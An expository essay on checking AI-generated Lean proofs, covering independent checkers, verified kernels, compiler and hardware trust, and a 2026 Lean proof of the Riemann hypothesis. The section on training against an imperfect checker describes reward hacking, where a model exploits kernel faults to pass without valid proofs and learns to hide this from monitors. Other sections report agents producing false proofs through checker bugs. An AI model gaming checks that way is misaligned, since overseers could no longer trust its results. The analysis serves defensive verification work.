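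The corner cases show that the checkers implement Lean's rules slightly differently. Lean's official release rejects several of these files, while its nightly build, a preview of a later version, accepts them. As far as anyone knows, these differences do not allow false theorems. But a recipient who requires every checker to accept a proof may end up rejecting a valid one.

Running several checkers takes fairly little processor time. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, nanoda about 16, and the fastest entry about one. A recipient who has already waited days for a proof can run half a dozen without much further delay.

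### When agreement between checkers counts

If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one invalid proof in 1,000, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept about one invalid proof in a million. This is a good reason to use a second checker against accidental errors. But the calculation assumes that nobody chose the proof to exploit faults in the checkers.

A generator that searches for faults can get a false proof past several checkers if each has some fault, because a single file can exploit a different fault in each. Kumar's Collatz file used one fault in Lean's kernel and a different one in nanoda. Suppose every checker has an even chance of containing a fault that a strong searcher could find. Then the probability that all of them have one is 1/4 for two checkers and 1/8 for three, even if their faults are unrelated. Extra checkers still help, but much less than the one-in-a-million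 figure suggests.

Checkers can also share faults. This table shows how two other checkers handled four of the faults in Lean's kernel or runtime. Lean4Lean is the independent checker written in Lean.

| Fault in Lean | nanoda (Rust) | Lean4Lean (Lean) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types | Did not have this fault | Had the same fault |
| Equality answers that depended on order | Rejected the false proofs | No result reported |
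| Undecided types treated as data | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have the fault |
| Counter overflow in the runtime | Not affected | Runs on the same runtime |

Lean4Lean had the nested-type fault because its author had ported that part from the official kernel. Nanoda accepted a false proof based on undecided types, although it is a separate program in another language. Two programmers who implement the same rules may easily overlook the same case. Two checkers might also make the same mistake because they use the same library. Since September, Lean has required version 6.3.0 or newer of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because older versions had bugs that could in rare cases make Lean unsound.

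Agreement between checkers is therefore most convincing when they work differently. Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates inductive types, which have caused so much trouble, into simpler constructions, so it depends less on the special rules that Lean's kernel needs. It caught both false proofs that an OpenAI agent produced using the fault in remembered equalities. A checker with a machine-checked soundness proof would provide another kind of evidence. But adding checkers does not help if the statement in the challenge file is wrong or Comparator compares it incorrectly, because every checker will then accept the wrong theorem.

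Because the exported file contains the whole proof, anyone who has it can also recheck the proof after developers repair a fault. A correct proof should normally still pass, while one that relied on the fault will fail. The recipient should investigate any failure, since a new version may also impose limits that a correct proof exceeds. Lean 4.34.0, for example, limits each number the kernel computes to 128 MB, though users can raise the limit. For an important theorem, keeping the file and rechecking it every few months seems an easy precaution.

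### A wager on expert review

In 2026, two formal-methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas publicly bet $256 on whether a flawed proof could pass these checks and still fool people. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and appears to settle a significant question, but turns out to be flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining the proof, and the flaw must take at least 48 hours to find. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

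Both think that people will find more soundness faults and that some AI models will cheat. They disagree about whether experts would notice quickly.

Max has about eight years' experience with formal methods and also works in security. He argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on tasks that a machine can check, that such training regularly produces cheating, and that Lean will be no exception. He also thinks nobody can guarantee security, and cites Rowhammer, an attack that exploits the physics of a computer's memory chips to change the data in them. Innocent-looking Lean code might likewise have an effect that no reviewer anticipates.

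Thomas writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, programs that manipulate Lean code, for the Mathlib Initiative. He thinks an invalid proof would be hard to disguise from every kind of inspection. Reviewers can load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean without running any of the submitter's code, then print it, translate it back into source code and inspect each part. For instance, the faulty declaration in the Collatz file causes an error when written as ordinary source code. Code that interferes with Lean's normal processing also has to call certain distinctive functions, which reviewers can search for. But he worries about a small trick hidden in a huge proof, since a model can easily produce 100 million lines.

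The Collatz file offers some support to Thomas, because its reviewers could tell that it was a cheat. But Kumar published it as a demonstration for the launch of his company, which uses a verified checker, and apparently did not try hard to hide the trick. Proofs from a model that had learned to avoid detection would be a harder test.

The terms of the bet also seem to help Max, because a wrong statement counts as a flaw. Thomas concedes that his analysis barely covers mistakes in the trusted statement, and his methods for inspecting proofs would not reveal one. Since the statements of famous problems get the most scrutiny, Max's most likely way to win is probably with a result significant enough to interest experts but dependent on new and complicated definitions.

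### Using a checker to train the generator

Both bettors worry most about a company training a model against an imperfect checker. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Proofs suit this method well because Lean can score an attempt without a human judge, and the developers reward the model when Lean accepts its proof.

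If the checker has a fault, a model can earn the reward without proving the theorem. Suppose a model usually fails on a set of hard problems but happens to submit a proof that exploits a fault. It earns the full reward, and training makes similar submissions more likely. The same trick may work on every other statement in the set, including false ones, so the model can soon earn more by using it than by learning mathematics. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers may add other models to flag suspicious proofs, but rewarding the first model for getting past these monitors may train it to hide what it is doing.

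Max and Thomas fear that a model that can defeat both Lean's kernel and the monitors could also deceive people in other settings. The faults found in 2026 don't settle whether the habit would carry over. Max says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its faults by looking for them or noticed some only because models had exploited them in training. Lean's release notes attribute them to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search. That would be encouraging for the checker's reliability, but it would be little evidence of what a model does when nobody has asked it to look for faults.

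Training could use the same precautions as proof competitions, with a sandbox, a fixed statement, an axiom list and several current checkers for every attempt. Developers could also mix in statements they know to be false and give no reward for proving them. A false statement has no valid proof, so any acceptance would reveal a fault. The developers could then repair the checker, find earlier proofs that used the same fault and undo the training that rewarded them. This method would miss a fault that the model exploited only on true statements. Developers would also have to stop a training run whenever they detected a fault, at considerable expense.

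## Proving the checker correct, and what must still be trusted

Tests show how a checker handles particular files. A proof about the checker's code can cover every possible file, including any that a hostile generator might produce. Several groups have proved such theorems. Each theorem has assumptions, and anyone who relies on a verified checker also relies on them.

### What a soundness proof consists of

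A complete soundness proof for a proof checker needs:

- a formal definition of the logic, which sets out the rules without regard to speed;
- a proof that the program accepts only statements that follow by those rules;
- an argument that the logic is consistent, so that the rules never lead to False.

The definition can be short. In *Lean4Lean*, Lean's expressions come in six kinds: variables, universes, named constants, functions, applications of a function to an argument, and "for all" statements, which include types such as A→B. The basic typing rules fit in a single figure, though inductive types need additional rules.

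The proof that the program is correct treats each kind of expression separately. For g(a), the program works out that g has type P→Q, works out the type of a, checks that it is P, and returns Q. The proof assumes that the program's answers for the smaller expressions g and a are correct. A rule of the logic then gives g(a) the type Q, so the answer for g(a) is also correct. Similar arguments for the other kinds cover every expression, because expressions are built from smaller ones.

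Real kernels take shortcuts, and each needs its own proof. Lean's kernel stores earlier answers, treats two expressions as equal if they occupy the same place in memory, and hands large multiplications to the GMP library. The proof for stored answers must show that each was correct when the kernel stored it and still applies when it is used. One of the faults that OpenAI's models found in 2026 was a failure of this kind.

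### Consistency and Gödel's limit

Logicians usually show that a logic is consistent by building a model, an interpretation in which the rules never lead from truth to falsehood. In his 2019 master's thesis, Mario Carneiro built a model of Lean that interprets each type as a set and each term as an element of a set. A true proposition becomes a set with one element, and a false one becomes the empty set. He proved that if Lean's rules give a term a type, then the term's value belongs to that type's set. The empty set has no elements, so no term can be a proof of False.

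The sets have to be very large. Each of Lean's universes is a type whose elements are themselves types, and one can combine those types in many ways without leaving the universe. To interpret universes, Carneiro uses inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes that one cannot reach from smaller sets by the usual operations, such as taking all the subsets of a set. ZFC, the standard set theory, cannot prove that any exist. But a single Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals. *Lean4Lean* states that Lean is consistent exactly when ZFC stays consistent after one adds, for every number n, an axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino relate the two systems more closely by showing that Lean and a set theory with inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements about whole numbers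 and sets of whole numbers.

Some assumption like this is necessary because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), which states that a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose Lean could prove, without further assumptions, that its checker never accepts a proof of False. If the checker also accepts every valid Lean proof, Lean would have proved its own consistency. The second condition is needed because a program that rejects everything also never accepts a proof of False. Such a proof would give little assurance anyway, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency.

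One way around the limit is to prove that the checker never accepts a proof of False if a certain stronger theory is consistent. Another is to prove a weaker result. For any particular n, you can prove in Lean that proofs using at most n universes never lead to False, because Lean's higher universes provide room for a model of the lower ones. You cannot prove this in Lean for all n at once. John Harrison used both methods in HOL Light in 2006. He proved that its logic is consistent if the axiom that an infinite set exists is left out, and he proved the full logic consistent after adding a stronger axiom.

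The assumption about set theory seems much safer than the assumption that 20,000 lines of C++ contain no serious mistake. Set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, while people found several faults in Lean's kernel in 2026 alone.

For many theorems, consistency is also enough to guarantee truth. Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but a checker accepted a proof of it. Then some numbers a, b, c and n would be a counterexample, which arithmetic alone could confirm. Adding that arithmetic to the file would give a proof of False. So a checker that can handle the arithmetic and never accepts a proof of False cannot accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem unless the theorem is true. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of the same kind, that every whole number passes a certain calculation.

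### Why comparing types is hard to verify

In Lean and Rocq, much of the difficulty of proving the checker correct comes from conversion, the test of whether two types are the same after unfolding definitions and calculating. Suppose a function has type A→B. The rules let us replace a type with an equal one, so if A→B equals C→D, the function also has type C→D and we can apply it to an input of type C. When the kernel computes the result, it substitutes that input into code that it checked for an input of type A. This is safe only if A and C are equal.

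Injectivity is the theorem that if A→B equals C→D, then A equals C. Its proof must cover every chain of steps that could connect the two function types, because a chain may be long and some types in the middle may not look like function types. A companion theorem, no-confusion, states that a function type never equals, say, the type of natural numbers.

Lennon-Bertrand (2025), in *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?*, separates three properties that a conversion test should have and identifies what is enough to prove each:

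| Property | Meaning | What is enough to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive soundness | If the test answers yes, the types are equal | Injectivity for types |
| Negative soundness | If it answers no, they differ | Injectivity for types and for terms |
| Termination | It always answers | Injectivity for types, plus normalisation |

Normalisation means that every calculation with well-typed terms ends. It implies consistency, because any proof of False would reduce to a finished form and False has none. So by Gödel's theorem, no system of this kind can prove its own normalisation. Injectivity doesn't imply consistency in this way, so one can prove injectivity from weaker assumptions. A checker that is only positively sound may run forever on some files, which is inconvenient but doesn't lead it to accept a false proof.

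Negative soundness matters too. A wrong "no" normally makes the kernel reject a good proof, but a kernel sometimes proceeds because the answer was no. One of Lean's faults in 2026 arose when the kernel could not establish that a type was a proposition and therefore treated it as data.

Lean's official equality is undecidable, so the kernel uses a stricter test that misses some equalities. *Lean4Lean*'s kernel proof also needs unique typing, which states that any two types of the same term are equal. Carneiro thought he had proved this in his thesis, but found a gap when he formalized the argument. The proof sorted derivations into numbered levels and needed a substitution to produce a derivation no higher than the higher of the two levels involved, but the two levels are added instead. He still believes that unique typing is true. His consistency argument can avoid it, but some of the kernel's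 shortcuts depend on it.

### How far the existing proofs go

Candle, a verified version of HOL Light presented in 2022, has the most complete proof. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. The proof extends to the machine code because Candle is written in CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler also has a machine-checked correctness proof. It also addresses the main weakness of the LCF architecture by showing that a user's code cannot forge a value of the theorem type. Higher-order logic is relatively modest, and its consistency can be proved in ordinary set theory without inaccessible cardinals. The proof still relies on HOL4 and on formal descriptions of the processor and of how the program communicates with the operating system.

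Lennon-Bertrand writes that nobody has matched this for a system like Rocq or Lean, despite 30 years of effort. The largest attempt for Rocq is MetaRocq, which has passed 200,000 lines. In 2020 its developers published a type checker for most of Rocq's kernel, without the module system and some other features, and proved in Rocq that it accepts only terms the formal rules allow. They had to take normalisation as an axiom. If Rocq's rules were inconsistent, the theorem would not stop the checker from accepting a proof of False. Anyone who runs the checker as a compiled OCaml program also relies on the OCaml compiler.

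The published version of *Lean4Lean* (2026) proves parts of the kernel correct. In June 2025 Carneiro had decided to leave unique typing as an unproved assumption and continue. One of his theorems is that whenever the kernel returns a type for an expression, both correspond to objects in the formal logic, and the logic's rules assign that type to the expression.

Carneiro's unfinished verification of Lean's kernel has already uncovered a bug that testing had missed. Carneiro was trying to prove correct a small function that reports whether an expression contains a certain kind of variable. The function reads a number from a field of limited size. For extremely deep expressions, which hardly anybody would have written a test for, the number did not fit, and the code called an error function that unexpectedly returned 0, meaning "no such variables", instead of stopping the program. Carneiro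 could not complete the proof for this case and found that the bug made the kernel unsound. The bug was then fixed.

Two Lean checkers from 2026, con-leche and con-ron, come with a stronger claim. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports that con-leche has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The article claims the same for nanoda, almost certainly by mistake, since nanoda accepted false proofs at least twice that year. De Moura, announcing Lean's verified kernels, is more careful and states the assumptions. The checker will not accept a proof of False if a certain set theory is consistent and the program runs as written.

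A theorem of this form is easy to read because its statement has to mention only the checker, the file, False and the assumption about set theory. The proof may use a long formal definition of Lean's logic, but a mistake in that definition couldn't undermine the conclusion, since the statement doesn't mention it.

Con-leche is also practical. It checks Mathlib in 17 minutes, about half the time the official kernel takes. On Lean Kernel Arena's tests it gave no wrong answers, but it declined nine of the 247 scored files, including two about local abbreviations and one large library called cedar. Declining rarely used features is a sensible way to keep the checker's correctness proof manageable, though the recipient needs another checker for files that use them.

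Con-ron declines the same nine tests and checks Mathlib in under ten minutes, but it is written in Rust, while con-leche is written in Lean. A theorem about a Lean program does not by itself apply to a Rust program that resembles it. Someone also has to prove that the two give the same answers, for example with Aeneas, which translates Rust code into Lean functions. Anyone relying on a verified checker needs to know exactly which program the theorem is about.

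### Below the source code

A proof that a program's source code is correct does not rule out errors introduced when the compiler turns that code into machine code. *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) accepts this risk for speed. Its checker handles certificates for problems whose variables are 0 or 1 and whose constraints are inequalities. Szeider proved in Lean that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the conclusion is true. If Lean's kernel had to process every step as an explicit proof, certificates with tens of thousands of steps would exhaust its memory, so PBLean runs the checker as compiled code. The result is a Lean theorem that other proofs can use, but it depends on the compiler. According to Lean's manual, the axiom audit lists this dependence as `Lean.trustCompiler`.

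A compiler can also insert malicious code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that added a secret password whenever it compiled the system's login program. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added the code for both tricks to that version. The tricks could then be deleted from the source code and would still reappear each time the compiler was compiled, so reading the source code would not reveal them. A compiler could tamper with a proof checker in the same way.

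David A. Wheeler later worked out a test for this, which compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler was really built from that source, and always turns the same source into the same machine code, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. When they match, a trick could remain hidden only if the second compiler contained it too, so the second compiler may be slow or generally unreliable.

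Compiled Lean programs also depend on Lean's C++ runtime. In a 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Nick Ward pointed out that proving an optimisation correct in Lean before copying it into C++ cannot rule out memory errors in the C++ version. A proof also cannot rule out memory errors in a runtime that it assumes to be correct. One of the arena's entries, con-agua, is written in x86-64 assembly, which a very simple program can translate into machine code, so most of the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

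The operating system loads the checker, gives it the file and keeps other programs out of its memory. If it supplies the wrong file, even a perfect checker will check the wrong proof. The processor may also have design errors. In 1994, people discovered that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong results for some divisions. A stray particle or an ageing memory chip can also occasionally flip a bit.

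Rerunning a check works particularly well against random hardware faults. Most such faults would crash the checker or make it reject a valid proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a random fault made the checker accept an invalid proof once in a billion runs. Two separate machines would both do so about once in 10^18 attempts. A generator can search for proofs that exploit faults in the checkers' code, but it cannot control random hardware faults. Using machines with different processors and operating systems also gives some protection against design errors.

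According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* (2026), dozens of people compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and got the same file, and an isolated rebuild at MIT matched it byte for byte. ENTER.CO gives the file's size as more than 61.5 billion bytes. Agreement on that scale makes it very unlikely that the result came from a random error or a single compromised computer. It would not expose a bug in the version of Lean that they presumably all used.

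Finally, we must trust whoever or whatever reads the checker's verdict. A script that treats the absence of an error message as success might record a crash as an acceptance. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes a safer convention, in which any failure of the program counts as a rejection. The reader may also misunderstand what the checker accepted. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) showed that Lean's ordinary tools would accept and display the theorem 1 + 0 = 0 if the file had redefined + to mean multiplication. The kernel was right to accept it, since 1 × 0 is 0. Comparator's check of definitions now guards against this.

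### Whether verification only moves the trust

With a verified checker, a reader can examine the soundness theorem and the few definitions it mentions instead of thousands of lines of kernel code full of caching and memory optimizations. People must still trust the statement of that theorem, the program that checked its proof, and the compiler and hardware underneath, which unverified checkers also depend on.

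The program that checked the soundness proof is also less of a worry than it first seems, because the proof is one fixed file that people can check with many different programs before relying on it for anything else. The arena's tests include a 669-megabyte file named con-leche, which presumably contains the checker and its proof. The official kernel accepts it in 3.6 minutes, Lean4Lean accepts it in about six, and nanoda accepts it as well. Con-leche itself accepts the file in about a minute and a half, but that is weak evidence, since a program that accepted everything would also accept its own soundness proof. If an AI model helped write the proof, it needs the same precautions as any other proof from an untrusted generator.

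The objection is strongest against assumptions that all the checkers share. Every Lean checker implements the same logic, usually with the same three axioms, so running more of them would not reveal a contradiction in the logic. Someone who doubts inaccessible cardinals can instead look at which universes a proof uses. If the proof uses only the lowest few, a model of it needs only a few of these cardinals, and sometimes a mathematician can rework the argument to need none.

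## A worked case: the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Nearly all of these precautions were applied to Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a few days. On 20 November 2026 he posted a four-page note on his website, with an archive of Lean code instead of the usual paper. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the archive, the code runs to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge also had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, drafted with Claude, which he chose not to publish.

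Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* summarises the note's timeline. Alpöge began in earnest on 6 October, turned to the distribution of primes on 20 October, found the decisive combination of methods on 15 November and reached the more general version the next day. He announced the result a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and Mint (2026) relays that he had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could do so. Alpöge rejects the cynical reading of the timing, which does not affect whether a checker accepts the proof.

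### What the five theorems state

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, which give its position on a plane. The zeta function equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for reasons that mathematicians understand well, and also at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all of those other points lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Their positions determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

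Alpöge did not have to write a formal version of this statement, because Mathlib already contained one. It has five parts:

| Part of the Lean definition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `s : ℂ` | Take any complex number s. |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | Suppose the zeta function is 0 at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1. |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | Then the real part of s is 1/2. |

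The third part of the Lean statement has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and the list has to start at −2. The fourth part is there because a Lean function returns a value for every input, so `riemannZeta` has an artificial value at 1, where the mathematical zeta function is undefined. In the last part, 1 / 2 means one half because the real part of s is a real number; Lean's division of natural numbers would give 0.

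Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the definition. They used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which states that an evenly spaced sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... contains infinitely many primes unless all its terms share a factor. That proof tested the definitions. The definition also predates Alpöge's proof, so nobody can have adjusted it to make his proof easier.

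The other four theorems concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. An example is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s and so on, where odd numbers with remainder 1 on division by 4 get a plus sign and those with remainder 3 get a minus sign. The zeros of this function govern how evenly the primes split between these two remainders. There is a similar family of functions for every other divisor. Alpöge's main claim about them is that every zero whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. The name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" often refers to a larger set of conjectures, and his theorems don't cover two important cases, Dedekind zeta functions and automorphic L-functions.

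### From the archive to a verdict

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. At MIT, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a running record of checks that bear on all four. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release he had these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
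| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | All 8,322 identical, byte for byte |
| Axiom audit of the five theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Replay every file through the official kernel | No rejections |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche's own comparison of the theorems with the challenge file | All five match |
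| Lean4Lean, on the compiled files | No rejections, though five files needed a higher limit on computing steps |

The second row guards against an unnoticed change to Mathlib, which could alter the theorem's meaning without changing its text. The challenge file imports only Mathlib, so a reader can learn what the checkers accepted from that file without reading the archive.

Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, recorded a second set of checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He compiled the archive, audited the axioms, replayed every file through the official kernel and ran nanoda, which checked 1,484,729 declarations. The checks finished on 21 November, and he also found no errors.

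The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release could not check the proof because it uses a kind of inductive type that they did not support. A newer version of con-leche handled it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed con-ron among the checkers that had examined the export.

That joint statement, which Lean's developers endorsed, answers Buzzard's questions one by one and expresses "full confidence" in the proof. It lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But Sutherland's runs of that kernel on the export were unfinished when he last updated the record above, and Maier reported that they were still going on the morning of 22 November, along with the final stage of Comparator. The communities may have relied on someone else's run. In any case, the official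 kernel had already accepted every file separately, though it read them in compiled form, which a hostile submission could in principle have tampered with. Buzzard said that he was waiting for Comparator.

Another result largely filled this gap, and it also gives readers a statement to check that doesn't involve the zeta function. Robin's inequality states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than 1.781 × n × ln(ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.781 is a rounded constant. The inequality fails for 5,040 itself, whose divisors add up to 19,344, because the limit is about 19,237. For 10,080 the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,877, so the inequality holds. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that it holds for every n above 5,040 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier reports that volunteers derived the inequality in Lean by combining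 Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization, and that the combined proof passed a full Comparator run. That run must also have covered Alpöge's proof, since the combined proof contains it. Anyone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read Robin's inequality instead, which needs only divisors and logarithms.

Claude helped with the checking as well as the proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. De Moura writes that Claude models also wrote con-leche and its soundness proof, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Readers who worry about a generator checking its own work can look instead to the official kernel, which Claude did not write, and to nanoda and Lean4Lean, which predate con-leche. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless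 somebody asked it to.

On the first day, before most of the checks had finished, James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98 or 99 per cent, according to a news report excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* His one reservation was that the Lean code might prove something other than the intended statement. The comparisons with Mathlib's definition resolve that reservation, and the remaining doubt seems small enough to ignore for any ordinary purpose. The checks establish that the five formal statements follow from Lean's axioms.

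### A shorter proof of the same theorems

Volunteers immediately tried to shrink the archive. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a project called rh-trim found that the closing argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the proof, while the rest builds the tools it needs, including whole theories that Mathlib lacks. Deleting everything that the final theorems don't use would have saved about 8 per cent at most, and the trimmed version never compiled.

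On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a rewrite of the proof, made with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, or 113,000 with comments and blank lines, which is less than 1 per cent of the original. Its readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code, with explanations for human readers. ITHome reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the rewrite takes one or two hours on a 12-core computer with 24 GB of memory if Mathlib is already built.

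Sernau gave only a rough account of his method. He replaced definitions with their contents until he had one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify, and then put definitions back in. This let him remove repetition between files that a tool working file by file would miss. Some parts needed new arguments. The rewrite omits a section of the original connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a separate open problem about prime numbers.

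The theorem statements are identical to Alpöge's, so nobody had to check their meaning again after the rewrite. Rubinstein compiled the 794 modules of the compact edition and ran Comparator in its strictest mode, which took five hours. The proof passed six kernels: nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche, con-ron, the official kernel, and a build of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. Waterloo's computers don't allow Comparator's sandbox, so Rubinstein ran it without one, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

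The rewrite is also some evidence for the original proof. If Alpöge's proof had depended on an obscure fault in a checker, simplifying it so heavily would probably have made it fail or exposed the fault. But the two proofs are not independent, since the rewrite came from the original and Claude wrote both.

### Finding out why the theorem is true

A person who has followed every check so far still has no idea why the zeros lie on the line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide that links the argument to the Lean code, breaks the proof into three steps:

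1. *A bound on the primes.* Take a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x and subtract its expected size. The proof shows that combinations of such sums stay below roughly the square root of x throughout long stretches of numbers, and that such stretches occur as far out as one likes.
2. *No zeros to the right.* A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would make the sums break that bound somewhere in a late enough stretch. So no such zero exists.
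3. *No zeros to the left.* The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero of real part 0.4, say, with one of real part 0.6. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left either, and all the non-trivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

The second and third steps use well-understood mathematics, and the difficulty is in the first. The guide's compilers checked the later steps separately in Lean, with the bound as an explicit hypothesis, which confirms that only the bound is missing.

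Rubinstein has been working on the bound. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea from his analysis, the construction of mathematical objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. As a simple illustration, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. Showing that something must be 0, or that it can't be, can be very useful in a proof.

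Rubinstein's working draft of 22 November is 265 pages long but is still not a complete written proof. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two simpler estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems and reduces the inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Lean has checked the whole argument, so the gaps are in the written explanation, not in the formal proof.

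One project later published a longer account of 1,687 pages, and Naskrecki prepared one of 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and no person has independently reviewed either account in full. Prose written by a language model can contain mistakes that the Lean code does not, so a careful reader has to keep checking the text against the code.

### Mathematicians on a proof nobody understands

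Alpöge wrote in his note that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand. An author can normally answer questions about a proof, say which ideas are new and credit the old ones, but nobody could do that here. Conrad had an interest in the matter, because he supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who had worked for almost 12 years, without AI, on a different proof of the hypothesis. Masullo's draft appeared on the same day. Conrad finds it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo does not consider it ready to submit. Masullo can explain his 900-page draft, but it has no certificate, and mathematicians were still working through it in late November.

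Other mathematicians took a milder view. According to TecnoAndroid, Maynard said that establishing a theorem is different from explaining why it is true, and that somebody now has to pick out the essential ideas from an enormous formalization. Terence Tao stressed how long it takes to absorb such a work. Shing-Tung Yau was confident that an explanation accessible to mathematicians would come. Hector Pasten, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, said that the proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, provided it was both correct and understood.

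Correctness has some value by itself. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalization, and they no longer depend on an unproved conjecture. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast primality test that is always correct if the generalized hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Programmers can now rely on it without knowing anything about the proof.

It is less clear whether mathematicians can build on a proof they don't understand. On 29 November, nine days after the original release and well before anyone had a full written explanation, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number systems. That suggests that AI systems, at least, can extend the work before people understand it. But an independent check found that Axiom's proof relies on three extra axioms, which stand in for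 published theorems, and Root.cz cautions that somebody still has to confirm that the axioms state those theorems accurately.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that on 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved". A computer check alone meets none of the three conditions. Even if a journal had published a proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have considered it before November 2028. The delay seems reasonable because the prize rewards a contribution to mathematics, and the wait gives people time to work out what that contribution is.

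### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once, many harder to assess than Alpöge's proof. According to Xena, around 45 per cent come with some Lean code, though Buzzard also gives a count of 290, which would be 40 per cent. The rest have only prose, and three of those have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Lean code alongside a paper doesn't mean that Lean has checked the paper's main result. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, in full generality. The headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the same thing. OpenAI never claimed that the two were the same. The code may state the main result for the other 250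 or so papers, about a third of the total. Buzzard has no reason to think that they would fail his tests, but nobody had yet run the tests on many of them.

The Riemann hypothesis was also unusually easy to check in one respect, because Mathlib already contained its statement. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebraic structure. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully.

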